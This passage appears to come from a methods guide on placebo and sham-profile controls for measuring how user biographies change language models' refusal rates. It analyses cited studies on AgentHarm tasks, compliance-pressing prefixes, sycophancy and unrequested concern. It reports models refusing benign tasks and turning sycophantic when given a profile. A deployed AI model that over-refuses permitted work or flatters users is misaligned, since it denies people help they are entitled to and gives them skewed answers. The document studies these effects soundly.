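Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, used graded swaps earlier and found a different pattern. Their system predicts which reply to a post on Change My View, a Reddit forum for debate, persuaded the post's author to reconsider. The test set had 133 posts by 41 authors. For each post, the researchers ranked the other authors by the similarity of their past posts. They then replaced the author's profile with that of the most similar author, the third or fifth most similar, one in the middle of the ranking, or a dissimilar one.

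Both models that Zhang and colleagues tested performed best with the author's own profile. Performance dropped most when that profile was replaced with a similar author's, and partly recovered as the replacements became less similar. They suggest that two people who write about the same things may find different replies persuasive, so a similar profile leads the model to confidently apply the wrong preferences. A dissimilar profile provides a weak or irrelevant personal signal, so the model falls back on general knowledge. They did not test this explanation separately.

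Each profile in *PRIME* also included a small set of additional model parameters trained on that author's history, so swapping profiles changed the model along with the prompt. A prompt-only swap might have produced a different pattern.

*PRIME* and the work by Romanova and colleagues reached opposite results, which is a reason to define similarity between profiles by whatever could affect the outcome. Neither study measured refusals, for which the relevant traits might be occupation, age or health. Two profiles with similar wording could differ on all three.

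### A placebo made from someone else's errors

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) applied the same logic to programming. When a small language model's code fails a test, the model is often run again with a prompt that describes the error. İşcan asked whether the description helps because of its content or because of the form of the new prompt. The experiment used 40 tasks that had proved difficult for a small coding model, with four attempts per task in each condition.

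One condition gave the model information about its actual errors. A second kept the task and layout but replaced the error facts with a block that contained none, roughly equivalent to filler text. A third used errors from a different task, roughly equivalent to a swapped profile. The fourth was a baseline that İşcan describes as free of intervention. The model solved 10 tasks at least once with its actual errors, 12 with the block containing no error facts, 8 with errors from another task and 7 in the baseline.

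İşcan required in advance that the real error information beat the baseline, to show that the new prompt had an effect, and beat both placebos, to attribute the gain to its content. It beat the baseline by three tasks, exactly the required margin, although a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. It trailed the empty block by two tasks, so it failed the second requirement. A researcher with only the baseline might have credited the error information with an improvement that an empty block could match.

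İşcan repeated the test by training the model on error descriptions instead of putting them in the prompt. The trained model solved 8 tasks, the same number as the untrained one, while a model trained on descriptions shuffled between tasks solved 10.

These results don't show that error information is useless. In each main comparison, at most eight tasks had different outcomes in the two conditions, and İşcan states that the study did not test for equivalence. The prompts also weren't exactly equal in length. The experiment measured whether code worked, not refusals, but a refusal study could likewise require a real profile's results to differ from both the no-context baseline and its sham before crediting the profile's facts. The baseline requirement needs an exception for profiles where the effect of adding context and the effect of its content cancel out.

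### The smallest set for three common claims

Many studies need only two or three of the six conditions, depending on what they claim.

The claim "Turning on memory makes this chatbot refuse less" is about the total effect, so testing it requires only the no-context baseline and the user's own profile, in the wrapper the product actually uses.

To show that the facts in a user's profile make the model refuse less, a researcher needs to compare the user's own profile with a sham profile that has the same wrapper, length and position. Claiming that those facts explain most of the change also requires a no-context baseline, because the total change is measured from that baseline.

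To test the claim that a model takes into account whether a request suits the user, researchers need to pair every profile with every request, so that each request appears with its own user's profile and with profiles swapped in from other users. They also need a baseline with no user context to separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch. If the claim is about an individual chemistry teacher and not chemistry teachers in general, some of the swapped profiles have to come from other chemistry teachers.

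## Writing sham profiles and checking that they are neutral

A sham profile is neutral for a request if none of its facts gives the model a reason to treat that request differently. Adding the sham may still change the refusal rate, and this change is the context effect. Keeping only the shams that leave the refusal rate at the no-context baseline would therefore be a mistake, because it would force the measured context effect to zero and count the real profile's whole effect as the content effect.

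Researchers have to judge neutrality in other ways. They can write the sham profile under rules that limit how it differs from the real one, ask readers to rate how relevant the sham is to the request, and check whether several shams with different facts produce similar refusal rates.

### A worked example

Consider the request "How do burglars open a locked patio door?" Someone who wants to secure a back door might ask this, but a cautious model might refuse because the answer could help a burglar. The following invented prompt stands for the condition with the user's real profile:

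> Background: I fit locks and patio doors for a firm in Leeds. Thieves emptied my flat last spring, and I still sleep badly. I have two sons, and I play chess on Sundays. I enjoy these chats, and thank you for your help!
>
> Question: How do burglars open a locked patio door?

The researcher first fixes the system prompt, the request, the position of the profile and the wrapper (the text that introduces the profile), so that everything outside the profile is the same in every condition. A study of a particular product should use that product's wrapper, as closely as the researcher can reconstruct it. Other studies can use a wrapper that suits all the texts. For example, "Background:" can introduce a passage about tides more naturally than "About me:" can.

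Next, the researcher marks every fact that might make someone more or less willing to answer. A door fitter needs to know how burglars work, and a victim of theft has reason to worry about them, so the sham must leave out both facts. The sons, the chess and the thanks have nothing to do with patio doors, so they can stay word for word. Keeping them leaves fewer differences between the real and sham profiles that could affect the response.

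The researcher then replaces each marked fact with one of the same form. A baker, like a door fitter, has a skilled manual job with an employer in a named city. The theft needs a replacement that is about as private and upsetting. "Debts swallowed my savings last spring" has the right length and grammar, but money trouble is a motive for burglary and could make the model more suspicious. An operation has no such connection. With the same wrapper and question around it, the finished sham reads:

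> I bake bread and birthday cakes for a shop in Leeds. I had knee surgery last spring, and I still sleep badly. I have two sons, and I play chess on Sundays. I enjoy these chats. Thank you for your help!

The filler text has the same length but describes nobody:

> Most coasts have two high tides and two low tides daily. The moon's pull causes most of this regular rise and fall. The sun also raises tides, but they are much smaller. Tides are largest soon after a new or full moon.

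| Feature | Real profile | Sham profile | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Words in each sentence | 11, 11, 10, 10 | 11, 11, 10, 10 | 11, 11, 10, 10 |
| Uses of "I" or "my" | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Specific personal details | Leeds, last spring, Sundays | Leeds, last spring, Sundays | None |
| Private or upsetting facts | Theft, poor sleep | Operation, poor sleep | None |
| Thanks and exclamation mark | Yes | Yes | No |
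| Instructions to the model | None | None | None |
| Facts that bear on the request | Job, theft | None intended | None |

A sham that said only "I have a job and some hobbies" would contain no relevant facts, but would sound less like a real person than a profile that names a city and a day of the week. If the sham left out the operation and the poor sleep, any extra care in the model's replies to a troubled user would count as part of the content effect. Some real profiles also contain instructions, such as "Always answer in full", which should appear word for word in both versions unless they are the subject of the study.

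The sham should match the real profile in both number of items and length. In an experiment from *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), models read 39 statements about two groups of animals and chose a teammate from one of them. One group had 26 statements and the other had 13, with the same share describing good behaviour in each. Nine models chose the group with fewer statements 15% of the time on average. When four models read 13 statements about each group, they chose that same group between 37% and 52% of the time, so most of the preference seems to have come from the amount of information. The extra statements also made the text about one group longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of their length.

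Equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and an uncommon word may be one token for one model and three for another. The researcher should run each complete prompt, including the wrapper, through the tokenizer of every model in the study and swap words until the counts are equal or nearly equal. If no single text matches for every model, a shared text with a small mismatch is usually better than a different sham for each model, because different shams would make the models harder to compare.

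A difference of one or two tokens is unlikely to matter much in a short biography. In the padding experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues, refusals began to shift only after thousands of tokens. A strange phrase added to equalize the counts could easily distort the results more than the mismatch would.

### Padding, neutral sentences or a fictional person

The simplest way to match length is to repeat a meaningless word. Nyoma (2026) did this in *Rift*, which studies whether a model's internal activity differs between honest answers and prompted lies. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, and length affects the study's measure of how spread out the activity is. Nyoma therefore added repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until both kinds of prompt had the same number of tokens.

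Padding the honest prompts raised their average from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies. This closed about a quarter of the original gap, although the lie still scored higher for all 20 facts. The test used one small model and a measure unrelated to refusals, but it illustrates that meaningless padding can have an effect.

Repetition can match length exactly and adds no facts. But hardly anyone writes "Note:" dozens of times before a question, and a model may react to such odd text. Neutral sentences, such as the passage about tides, avoid this problem and keep ordinary grammar. Their subject must be unrelated to the request, so a paragraph about household chemicals would be poor filler for a question about cleaning products.

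Measuring the content effect requires a sham profile of a fictional person, because padding and neutral sentences lack the voice, warmth and personal details of a real profile.

A fictional person is also harder to write, particularly when the researcher wants to change only the length of a profile. The researcher can double the profile by adding a new item for each existing one, rejecting any that repeats or contradicts another item or bears on the request. Putting the new items first keeps the original items in the same order and at the same distance from the request. But the new items still add information about the user, and the original items are now further from the start of the profile. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding more profile text of this kind, which includes more than the effect of length.

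### Facts that imply other facts

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they describe an imaginary person or country. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a country "a democracy" also changed what respondents believed about its location. If those respondents become less willing to support an attack on the country, the reason could be its political system or where they imagine it to be. Two descriptions are information equivalent if they differ in the attribute under study but leave respondents with the same beliefs about everything else.

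Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. Encouraging respondents to think about the scenario abstractly did not work. Stating background details evened out beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about others. The third remedy added a chance event to the scenario that determined the attribute, much as a narrow election result might determine who governs. This could even out all the background beliefs, but it created other difficulties.

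A sham profile can fail in the same way. "Surgeons replaced my hip last spring" has as many words as the sentence about the knee and would fit the table equally well, but hip replacements are most common among older people, and a model might be less suspicious of a pensioner who asks about burglary. The knee operation suggests less about age. The model may still associate a door fitter and a baker with different sexes, incomes or levels of education. The researcher could state that both are 45-year-old men, which should settle age and sex but not income or education.

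The researcher can look for such differences by showing the model each profile without the request and asking it to estimate the user's age, sex, income, education and nationality. If the estimates differ between the door fitter and the baker, the sham needs another detail or job. The check is imperfect because the estimates a model gives when asked may not be the ones that affect its refusals.

The content effect includes whatever the model infers from the stated facts. The researcher therefore needs to remove these differences only to support a narrower claim, such as that the model responds to the user's professional need for the information.

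### Scoring and freezing the texts

Other readers may notice connections that the writer of a sham profile missed. The researcher can give several raters a mixture of real and sham profiles, each next to a request, without revealing which profiles are shams or what the study predicts. The raters score how much each profile sentence should affect a careful person's willingness to answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). They also score each profile for warmth, sensitivity and how believable the person seems.

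Raters will probably guess that a profile is real if it describes a door fitter and the request is about patio doors. To make relevance a weaker clue, the researcher can also pair real profiles with unrelated requests, such as the door fitter's profile with a question about medication. The researcher should set the rules for rejection before collecting scores. For example, the researcher might reject any sham sentence with an average relevance score above 1.5, or with a score of 4 or 5 from any rater.

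At least two raters should score independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Mai and colleagues used this arrangement for a different task, sorting features of a model's internal activity into categories. Their two experts agreed on 84.2% of the features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and chance agreement is corrected for. If raters disagree much more than this about relevance, their question may be too vague.

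Human raters are better at spotting a bad sham profile than at proving that one is neutral. They judge what should matter to a sensible reader, but a model may respond to a word that no reader would notice. A language model can screen hundreds of shams cheaply, but its scores are also opinions about relevance and don't measure how the tested model will respond.

After these checks, the researcher freezes the texts. Anyone who kept rewriting shams after seeing the refusal rates could unintentionally end up with the ones that gave the most interesting content effect. If the researcher needs a trial run to find technical faults, it should use requests that won't appear in the main test.

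*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026), a study of how language models solve mathematics problems, gives an example of careful freezing. Farmanfarmaian registered the design of a set of follow-up tests, which included a placebo, and the rules for interpreting their results before generating the data. Farmanfarmaian also stored a digital fingerprint of each prompt, a short code that changes if even one character changes, and checked the fingerprints for all 1,636 responses.

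Researchers should settle the scoring method at the same time. If a language model identifies refusals, it should receive the request and the answer but not the profile. Otherwise, the profile could affect the scoring as well as the tested model's answers, and the experiment would mix the two effects.

### Why one sham is not enough

Even a carefully written sham may have some peculiarity that affects refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests with the real profile, and 31%, 33%, 34%, 35% and 42% with five different shams. A researcher who had written only one of these shams would report a content effect between −1 and −12 points, depending on the sham. Averaging the five shams gives a refusal rate of 35% and a content effect of −5 points.

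Some of this spread would be due to chance, and testing more requests would reduce that part. But if something in the fifth sham makes the model more cautious, testing more requests would only measure that effect more precisely. A researcher who used only one sham couldn't tell how unusual it was.

In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2022) recommend averaging over many placebos when researchers don't know exactly which side effects of the treatment the placebo must reproduce. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate 5,000 placebo texts for two survey experiments. This also reduces the researchers' influence over the choice of placebo.

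Their approach needs some adaptation for user profiles. Thousands of loosely related texts would average out the peculiarities of each one, but they wouldn't match a particular profile in length, tone and sensitivity. A researcher could instead have a language model draft a few hundred matched shams, discard those that fail the relevance check, and pick several of the remainder at random. Another sham for the door fitter, for example, might change the first two sentences as follows:

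> I tune pianos and church organs for a firm in Leeds. Floodwater ruined my flat last spring, and I still sleep badly.

This version has the same structure as the baker's, but it replaces the operation with damage to the user's home. If the model refuses at about the same rate with both, neither the baking nor the operation is likely to have much influence. But shams written from one template can share a flaw. Both of these users sleep badly, so comparing them wouldn't reveal an effect of poor sleep. The real profile also mentions poor sleep, so its effect should largely cancel out when the content effect is calculated.

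An experiment on sycophancy suggests how much the choice of profile can matter. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic answers and tested them under 20 personalization conditions. For 57.8% of the queries, at least three-quarters of the user profiles led to sycophancy. For 5.5%, no more than a quarter did, and the remaining 36.7% fell in between.

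Researchers who tested only one profile per query could have attributed many of these answers to that user's traits, when most other profiles would have had the same effect. But for more than a third of the queries, the result depended heavily on the profile, so a single sham profile could also mislead. The share of queries for which most profiles have the same effect is probably smaller among ordinary queries, because the sample contained only queries that had already led to sycophancy.

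Similar refusal rates across several shams are evidence that their facts don't matter, but a statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two shams are equivalent. To show equivalence, the researcher needs to decide in advance how large a difference would be negligible, then check whether the whole uncertainty interval falls within that margin. Farmanfarmaian did this for two layouts of the same prompt, with a margin of 5 percentage points either way. Accuracy differed by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.8 to 6.8, which exceeded the margin, so the test didn't establish that the layouts were equivalent.

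If one sham stands out, as the 42% sham does, the researcher should reread it but shouldn't drop it just because it is inconvenient. If it contains a relevant fact, it is fairest to explain the problem and report the results with and without it.

### When the model uses material from the sham

Even a sham unrelated to the request can contain something the model acts on. Farmanfarmaian tested whether seeing wrong solutions to a mathematics problem helps or harms a small model's own attempt. The model saw the problem alone in one condition and with four wrong solutions to it in another. The placebo condition replaced these with solutions to other problems, matched by word count, and excluded any whose answer was also correct for the original problem.

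| What the model saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 29.1% |
| The problem and four wrong solutions to it | 17.3% |
| The problem and four solutions to other problems | 12.7% |

Unrelated solutions, used as the placebo, lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points (95% interval 9.1 to 24.1), at least as much as flawed solutions appeared to. The 4.6-point gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Without the placebo, a reader might have concluded that flawed reasoning about a problem misleads the model.

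The placebo wasn't inert, though. Of the 192 wrong answers in that condition, 104 matched an answer printed in one of the unrelated solutions. Some matches may be coincidences, but two competition problems seldom have the same answer, so the model was probably copying. The accuracy loss in this condition therefore can't be attributed to length alone. The long prompts averaged about 18,700 tokens and the short ones about 200, but the long prompts also presented the task differently and contained answers the model could repeat. Farmanfarmaian notes that attributing the difference in results between the real solutions and the placebo to relevant content assumes that the two differ only in relevance.

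In a refusal study, a flawed sham would lead the model to respond to something in the sham instead of the request. If the sham mentioned that the user was writing a complaint to a landlord, the model might offer to help with the letter and ignore the question about patio doors, which the judge might count as a refusal. The fix is to remove anything the model could act on or repeat, such as tasks, questions, unfinished plans and opinions.

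A researcher can check whether a particular detail is responsible by changing only that detail. Farmanfarmaian did this with the wrong solutions to the same problem, replacing their stated answers with other wrong values. Outputs matched the new values 6.8 percentage points more often than when the prompt showed the original ones (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8), so the displayed answers did influence the model. But hiding the stated answers didn't measurably improve accuracy. Some of them still appeared earlier in the solutions, and other features of the long prompt may also have lowered accuracy. A researcher who removes a suspicious detail from a sham should therefore test whether the new version still has the problem.

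### When irrelevant facts turn up in the answer

Models also mention irrelevant personal facts. Wang and colleagues gave 13 models profiles with ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state, and asked them questions whose answers don't depend on the user. A language model scored each answer on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100, where 100 means no unnecessary references to the profile. With a profile in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. Without a profile, all three scored above 99.

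In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer by comparing it to crime statistics. In another, a student who had recently become a parent asked what a balance sheet shows, and the model explained it correctly and then recommended counselling services. Unrequested concern like this is a particular risk for refusal studies, because a model that treats a user as vulnerable may add warnings or decline to answer.

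A sham profile can still be neutral if the model refers to it. If a model mentions the baker's job as often as the door fitter's, it may do the same with any profile, and the mentions would then be part of the context effect. It is more worrying if one detail, such as the user's poor sleep, appears often in refusals and seldom in other answers. The researcher can count how often answers mention each fact and then run the sham again with the suspicious fact replaced. If the refusal rate changes and the new fact passes the same relevance check, the researcher should use it in the final version and freeze that version before the main test.

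Counting how often a model mentions the profile will miss cases where the profile changes an answer without being mentioned. GPT-5.4-mini hardly ever mentioned a profile unnecessarily, but on other questions its score for resisting sycophancy fell from 99.5 to 64.6 when it was given a profile.

Rewriting the sham is a safer way to prevent irrelevant references than instructing the model to first consider whether the personal information is necessary, unless the product under study has a similar instruction. When Wang and colleagues used such an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0. But the instruction would become part of the wrapper and could itself change refusals.

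### When the sham contains the active ingredient

A sham may also share some of the relevant content it was supposed to leave out. Suppose a model refuses 40% of a set of requests about locks with no profile, 20% with the door fitter's profile, and 38% with a neutral sham. The content effect is then −18 points. If the sham instead describes someone who sells door handles, it also gives the user a professional reason to ask about locks, and the refusal rate with the sham falls to 26%. The content effect then appears to be only −6 points, although the effect of the real profile hasn't changed.

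A dispute about scientific productivity involves the same kind of error. An earlier paper reported that scientists published more after they started using language models. It set each scientist's start date as the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as partly machine-written. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that this rule could create an apparent rise by itself. The month before someone's first flag has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a month with few papers of any kind. They replaced the detector's flags with placebo flags that carried no information about language model use, and argued that any rise after a placebo flag must come from the dating rule.

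*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the original team's reply, argues that the placebo was contaminated. Someone who publishes more papers has more chances to be flagged, so a rise in output makes both real and placebo flags more likely. Scientists whom the detector had identified as language model users were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common in the placebo group as expected by chance. The placebo group would therefore show part of any real rise in output, so similar curves in both groups couldn't prove that the real rise was zero.

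Kusumegi and colleagues then set the random flags to mark the same share of papers as the detector. The rise after the detector's flags was still larger, by 0.119 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.068 to 0.169), or roughly 13%. They consider this estimate cautious because contamination makes the placebo's rise too large. They are defending their own result and don't claim that language models caused the increase, but their point about placebos doesn't depend on whether they are right about productivity.

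A contaminated sham usually makes the content effect on refusals look smaller than it is. A difference between the real profile and the sham is then still evidence that the facts matter, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that they don't. This holds only if the leftover content pushes refusals in the same direction as the real profile. The sham about debts could instead raise refusals by arousing suspicion, which would make the content effect look too large.

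A sham may be contaminated if it changes refusals mainly on the same requests as the real profile. If the sham about door handles lowers refusals of questions about locks but not of questions about medication, its facts are probably relevant to locks. A neutral sham could produce a similar pattern if the lock questions were closer to the borderline between answering and refusing, so the researcher should also run a second sham, with an unrelated job, on both sets of questions. If only the door-handle sham lowers refusals of the lock questions, the researcher should replace it.

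### A length-matched control that worked

Mai and colleagues tested a placebo instruction, and it behaved much as a placebo should. They had found that a reminder to compare proportions made three small models less biased toward the group with more statements. Another reminder, to consider other explanations, made the models less likely to infer a connection between two events, such as a colleague's emails to the boss and a lost promotion. Both reminders also changed the models' internal activity. To check whether extra length or the mere presence of an instruction could explain those changes, they wrote placeholder reminders of about the same length.

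In the animal task, the placeholder contained instructions for the model to consider both groups, choose clearly in the correct format and explain the choice briefly. In the task about connected events, it contained instructions to read the scenario carefully, follow the rating scale and justify the rating. Neither placeholder mentioned proportions, other explanations or uncertainty.

The real and placeholder reminders both changed the internal features that respond to sentence structure and instructions, as any added instruction should. But in the task about connected events, only the real reminder substantially increased activity in features related to analysis and causal reasoning and reduced activity in features related to story details. In the task with the animals, the placeholder had smaller or inconsistent effects on the balance between features for good and bad behaviour. Added length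 and general instructions therefore don't seem to explain all of the real reminders' effects.

The lengths were only approximately equal, and this comparison covered the models' internal activity, not their choices. The placeholder also told the model to consider both groups, which might reduce the bias a little on its own. A stricter placeholder would ask only for a clear choice in the correct format and have the same number of tokens as the real reminder.

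## Calculating what remains, with an example using short biographies

The three conditions in Yildirim's study let us split a change in refusals into a context effect and a content effect. The study ran eight models on the 176 AgentHarm tasks with no biography, with a generic biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The generic biography is the sham profile, and the biography with the disclosure is the real one.

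Each of the eight models received three sets of tasks: benign tasks, harmful tasks, and the same harmful tasks with a prefix that pressed the model to comply. This gives 24 comparisons for each effect.

### Splitting the change

Yildirim reports refusal rates as percentages of 176 tasks. The table converts the rates for three cases back into numbers of tasks, which avoids small rounding errors.

| Model and tasks | No biography | Generic biography | With disclosure | Context effect | Content effect | Total effect |
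|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benign | 49 (27.8%) | 67 (38.1%) | 81 (46.0%) | +18 (10.2 points) | +14 (8.0) | +32 (18.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, benign | 34 (19.3%) | 49 (27.8%) | 57 (32.4%) | +15 (8.5) | +8 (4.5) | +23 (13.1) |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | 84 (47.7%) | 100 (56.8%) | 109 (61.9%) | +16 (9.1) | +9 (5.1) | +25 (14.2) |

Of the 18.2-point rise for Opus 4.5, 10.2 points came with a generic biography that doesn't mention health, which leaves 8.0 points for the mental health sentence. The generic biography accounts for 56% of the rise in Opus 4.5, 65% in Haiku 4.5 and 64% in DeepSeek 3.2.

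Such percentages only make sense when both effects have the same sign. With the prefix, Gemini 3 Pro refused 79 tasks without a biography, 104 with the generic one and 94 with the disclosure. The generic biography would account for 167% of the total effect, so percentage points are clearer. The generic biography raised refusals by 14.2 points, and adding the disclosure lowered them by 5.7.

Subtracting the right control can also change a conclusion about how strongly a fact affects a model. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often models left important information out of their answers. Gemini did so in 16% of answers with no memory and 64% with only a stored preference. It did so in 40% with a long memory that lacked the preference and 63% with the same preference added to it. The two rates with the preference are nearly equal, but the preference added 48 points on its own and only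 23, about half as much, in the long memory.

### Reading the significance tests

Yildirim tested the changes in refusals with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose outcome differs between two conditions. If the added text had no effect, those tasks should split about evenly between new refusals and refusals that disappeared. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Testing eight models gives eight chances of a false positive, so Yildirim also adjusted the p-values for the number of models in each comparison.

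After this correction, the generic biography changed refusals significantly in five of the 24 comparisons: Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on benign tasks, DeepSeek 3.2 on harmful tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 on harmful tasks with the prefix. All five were increases. Adding the disclosure to the biography didn't change refusals significantly in any of the 24.

This doesn't show that the disclosure has no effect. For Opus 4.5 on benign tasks, it added a net 14 refusals, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.013. Those two figures are consistent only with 21 new refusals and 7 tasks that Opus 4.5 no longer refused. The correction multiplies the smallest of the eight p-values by eight, which gives 0.100, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of those 7 tasks had been a new refusal instead, the adjusted value would have been about 0.03, and the effect would have counted as significant.

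Whether a result is statistically significant can also depend on how many models the correction for multiple comparisons covers. On benign tasks, the disclosure lowered the task score (the equivalent of the harm score) by 3.6 points in DeepSeek 3.2 and 5.0 in Sonnet 4.5. The adjusted p-values were 0.081 and 0.073 in the main analysis of eight models, but both were 0.042 in an appendix that covers only three, even though the score differences were the same.

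In two other comparisons, both on harmful tasks with the prefix, the disclosure significantly lowered the harm score even after correction for eight models. The score fell by 7.7 points in Gemini 3 Flash and 1.8 in Sonnet 4.5. The disclosure therefore seems to affect some models, although the harm score is a different measure from refusal.

A total effect can also be significant when neither of its parts is. With the prefix, Gemini 3 Flash refused 26.7% of tasks without a biography, 33.0% with the generic one and 40.9% when the biography included the disclosure. The total increase of 14.2 points was significant, but neither the 6.2 points from the generic biography nor the 8.0 from the disclosure was. The biography with the disclosure very probably made this model more cautious, but the tests can't establish how much each part contributed.

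The disclosure's effect may be as large as the generic biography's, even though five of the biography's effects were significant and none of the disclosure's were. In Opus 4.5 on benign tasks, the biography added 18 refusals and the disclosure added 14, yet only the biography's effect was significant. A rough 95% interval for the disclosure's effect, without the correction, runs from 2 to 14 points, which includes the biography's 10.2 points.

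To find out whether one effect is smaller than the other, a researcher has to test the difference between them. In each condition, a task scores 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise. The researcher subtracts the content effect from the context effect for each task, averages the results, and checks whether the uncertainty interval around the average excludes zero. This requires every task's outcome in all three conditions, which can't be recovered from the published tables.

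The averages suggest that the disclosure had less influence than the generic biography, particularly with the prefix. The table shows the average change in refusal rate across the eight models, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Generic biography added | Disclosure added |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | +3.1 | +2.1 |
| Harmful | +3.5 | +1.8 |
| Harmful, with the prefix | +5.4 | −0.8 |

### When the effects cancel

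The −0.8 in the last row combines large changes in both directions. With the prefix, the disclosure raised refusals by 8.0 points in Gemini 3 Flash and lowered them by 9.1 in GPT 5-mini and 8.0 in GPT 5.2.

GPT 5.2 is also an example of effects that cancel within one model. It refused 100 tasks (56.8%) without a biography, 113 (64.2%) with the generic one, and 99 (56.2%) with the disclosure. If the study had not tested the generic biography, it would have shown a difference of one task.

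This cancellation may not be real, because neither change is statistically significant. The p-value for adding the generic biography implies that about 60 tasks changed outcome, with roughly 37 new refusals and 24 that disappeared. With that many changes in both directions, chance could easily produce a net increase of 13 refusals.

Chance can also make two effects appear to cancel, because both are calculated from the refusal rate in the sham condition. If chance adds 10 refusals to that condition, the context effect will be 10 refusals too high and the content effect 10 too low. A researcher who suspects that two effects cancel should run the sham condition again, or add more shams, to see whether the refusal rate stays high.

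Averaging over different profiles can also hide opposite effects. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that traded in a simulated market and sometimes received reminders of their instructions. In a flat market, the reminders brought agents with a cautious persona closer to their target in 17 of 18 models, but moved agents with an aggressive persona further from theirs in 16 of the 18.

Refusals and harm can also rise together. When the harmful tasks included the prefix, adding the generic biography raised Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate by 14.2 points, but its average harm score also rose, from 22.8% to 28.0%. (Part of the appendix says the harm score decreased, but the tables show an increase.) The model may have started refusing tasks it would have failed anyway, while carrying out others more fully.

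### Refusal rates near 100%

Opus 4.5 refused 166 of the 176 harmful tasks without a biography, so adding one could have raised its refusal rate by at most 5.7 points. The generic biography raised the rate by 0.6 points, and the disclosure raised it by another 0.6. Because of that limit, these increases can't be compared directly with the much larger ones on benign tasks.

One way to compare changes from different starting rates is with odds, the number of refusals divided by the number of non-refusals. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because multiplying the odds by a given factor adds the same amount to the log-odds at any starting rate. The table shows Sonnet 4.5's results on harmful tasks with the prefix.

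| Condition | Refused | Not refused | Refusal rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 151 | 25 | 85.8% | 6.0 |
| Generic biography | 162 | 14 | 92.0% | 11.6 |
| With disclosure | 168 | 8 | 95.5% | 21.0 |

The generic biography had almost twice the effect of the disclosure in percentage points (6.2 against 3.4), but their effects were nearly equal in log-odds (0.65 and 0.60). The generic biography reduced the number of tasks that Sonnet 4.5 did not refuse from 25 to 14, and the disclosure reduced it from 14 to 8. Each reduced the number by a little over two-fifths, but the disclosure had a smaller effect in percentage points because it started from a smaller number.

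The choice of scale depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many more tasks its model will refuse should use percentage points. A researcher who wants to know whether a sentence affects two models similarly, despite their very different starting rates, may prefer log-odds, although this comparison assumes that the sentence multiplies the odds of refusal by a similar factor at every starting rate.

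Log-odds are also infinite at refusal rates of 0% and 100%. With the prefix, Haiku 4.5 refused 167 tasks without a biography, 173 with the generic one and all 176 with the disclosure. A common fix is to add half a task to both the refusals and the non-refusals. The disclosure then has almost twice the effect of the generic biography in log-odds, 1.96 against 1.03, but half the effect in percentage points. This reversal depends on three tasks and an arbitrary correction, so it would be unwise to read much into it.

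DeepSeek 3.2 has the opposite problem. With the prefix, it refused none of the harmful tasks in any of the three conditions, so both effects are zero. But because the prefix had removed every refusal, these tasks could not show whether a biography made the model slightly more cautious.

### How good is the generic biography as a control?

The wrapper, position and voice stay the same when the disclosure is added to the generic biography. The model that graded the agents' work also did not see the biographies. But adding the generic biography to a bare task introduces a wrapper, 23 words and a person at once, so the 10.2-point context effect in Opus 4.5 could come from any of these.

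The disclosure then adds a six-word sentence with no counterpart in the generic biography. The extra length alone is unlikely to matter. A bigger problem is that the sentence is private, while the rest of the biography is small talk. The content effect therefore includes any reaction to a user confiding something personal or mentioning a health problem, as well as any reaction specific to mental health. Adding a sentence such as "I have a small vegetable garden" to the generic biography would control for the extra sentence but not for its privacy.

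An appendix to the study uses a better, though still imperfect, control. Yildirim replaced the mental health sentence with "I have a chronic health condition" or "I have a physical disability", which are nearly the same length, similarly private and in the same position. Three models attempted the benign and harmful tasks without the prefix. The table shows the percentage-point change in refusal rate for each sentence, compared with the generic biography.

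| Model and tasks | Mental health condition | Chronic health condition | Physical disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2, benign | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT 5.2, benign | +0.6 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, benign | +2.8 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | +5.1 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT 5.2, harmful | +6.2 | −1.7 | +4.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, harmful | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

None of these changes was significant after correction, but the estimate still depends on the choice of control. On harmful tasks, using the chronic condition as the control instead of the generic biography reduces the estimated effect of the mental health sentence from 5.1 points to 2.8 in DeepSeek 3.2, but increases it from 6.2 to 8.0 in GPT 5.2.

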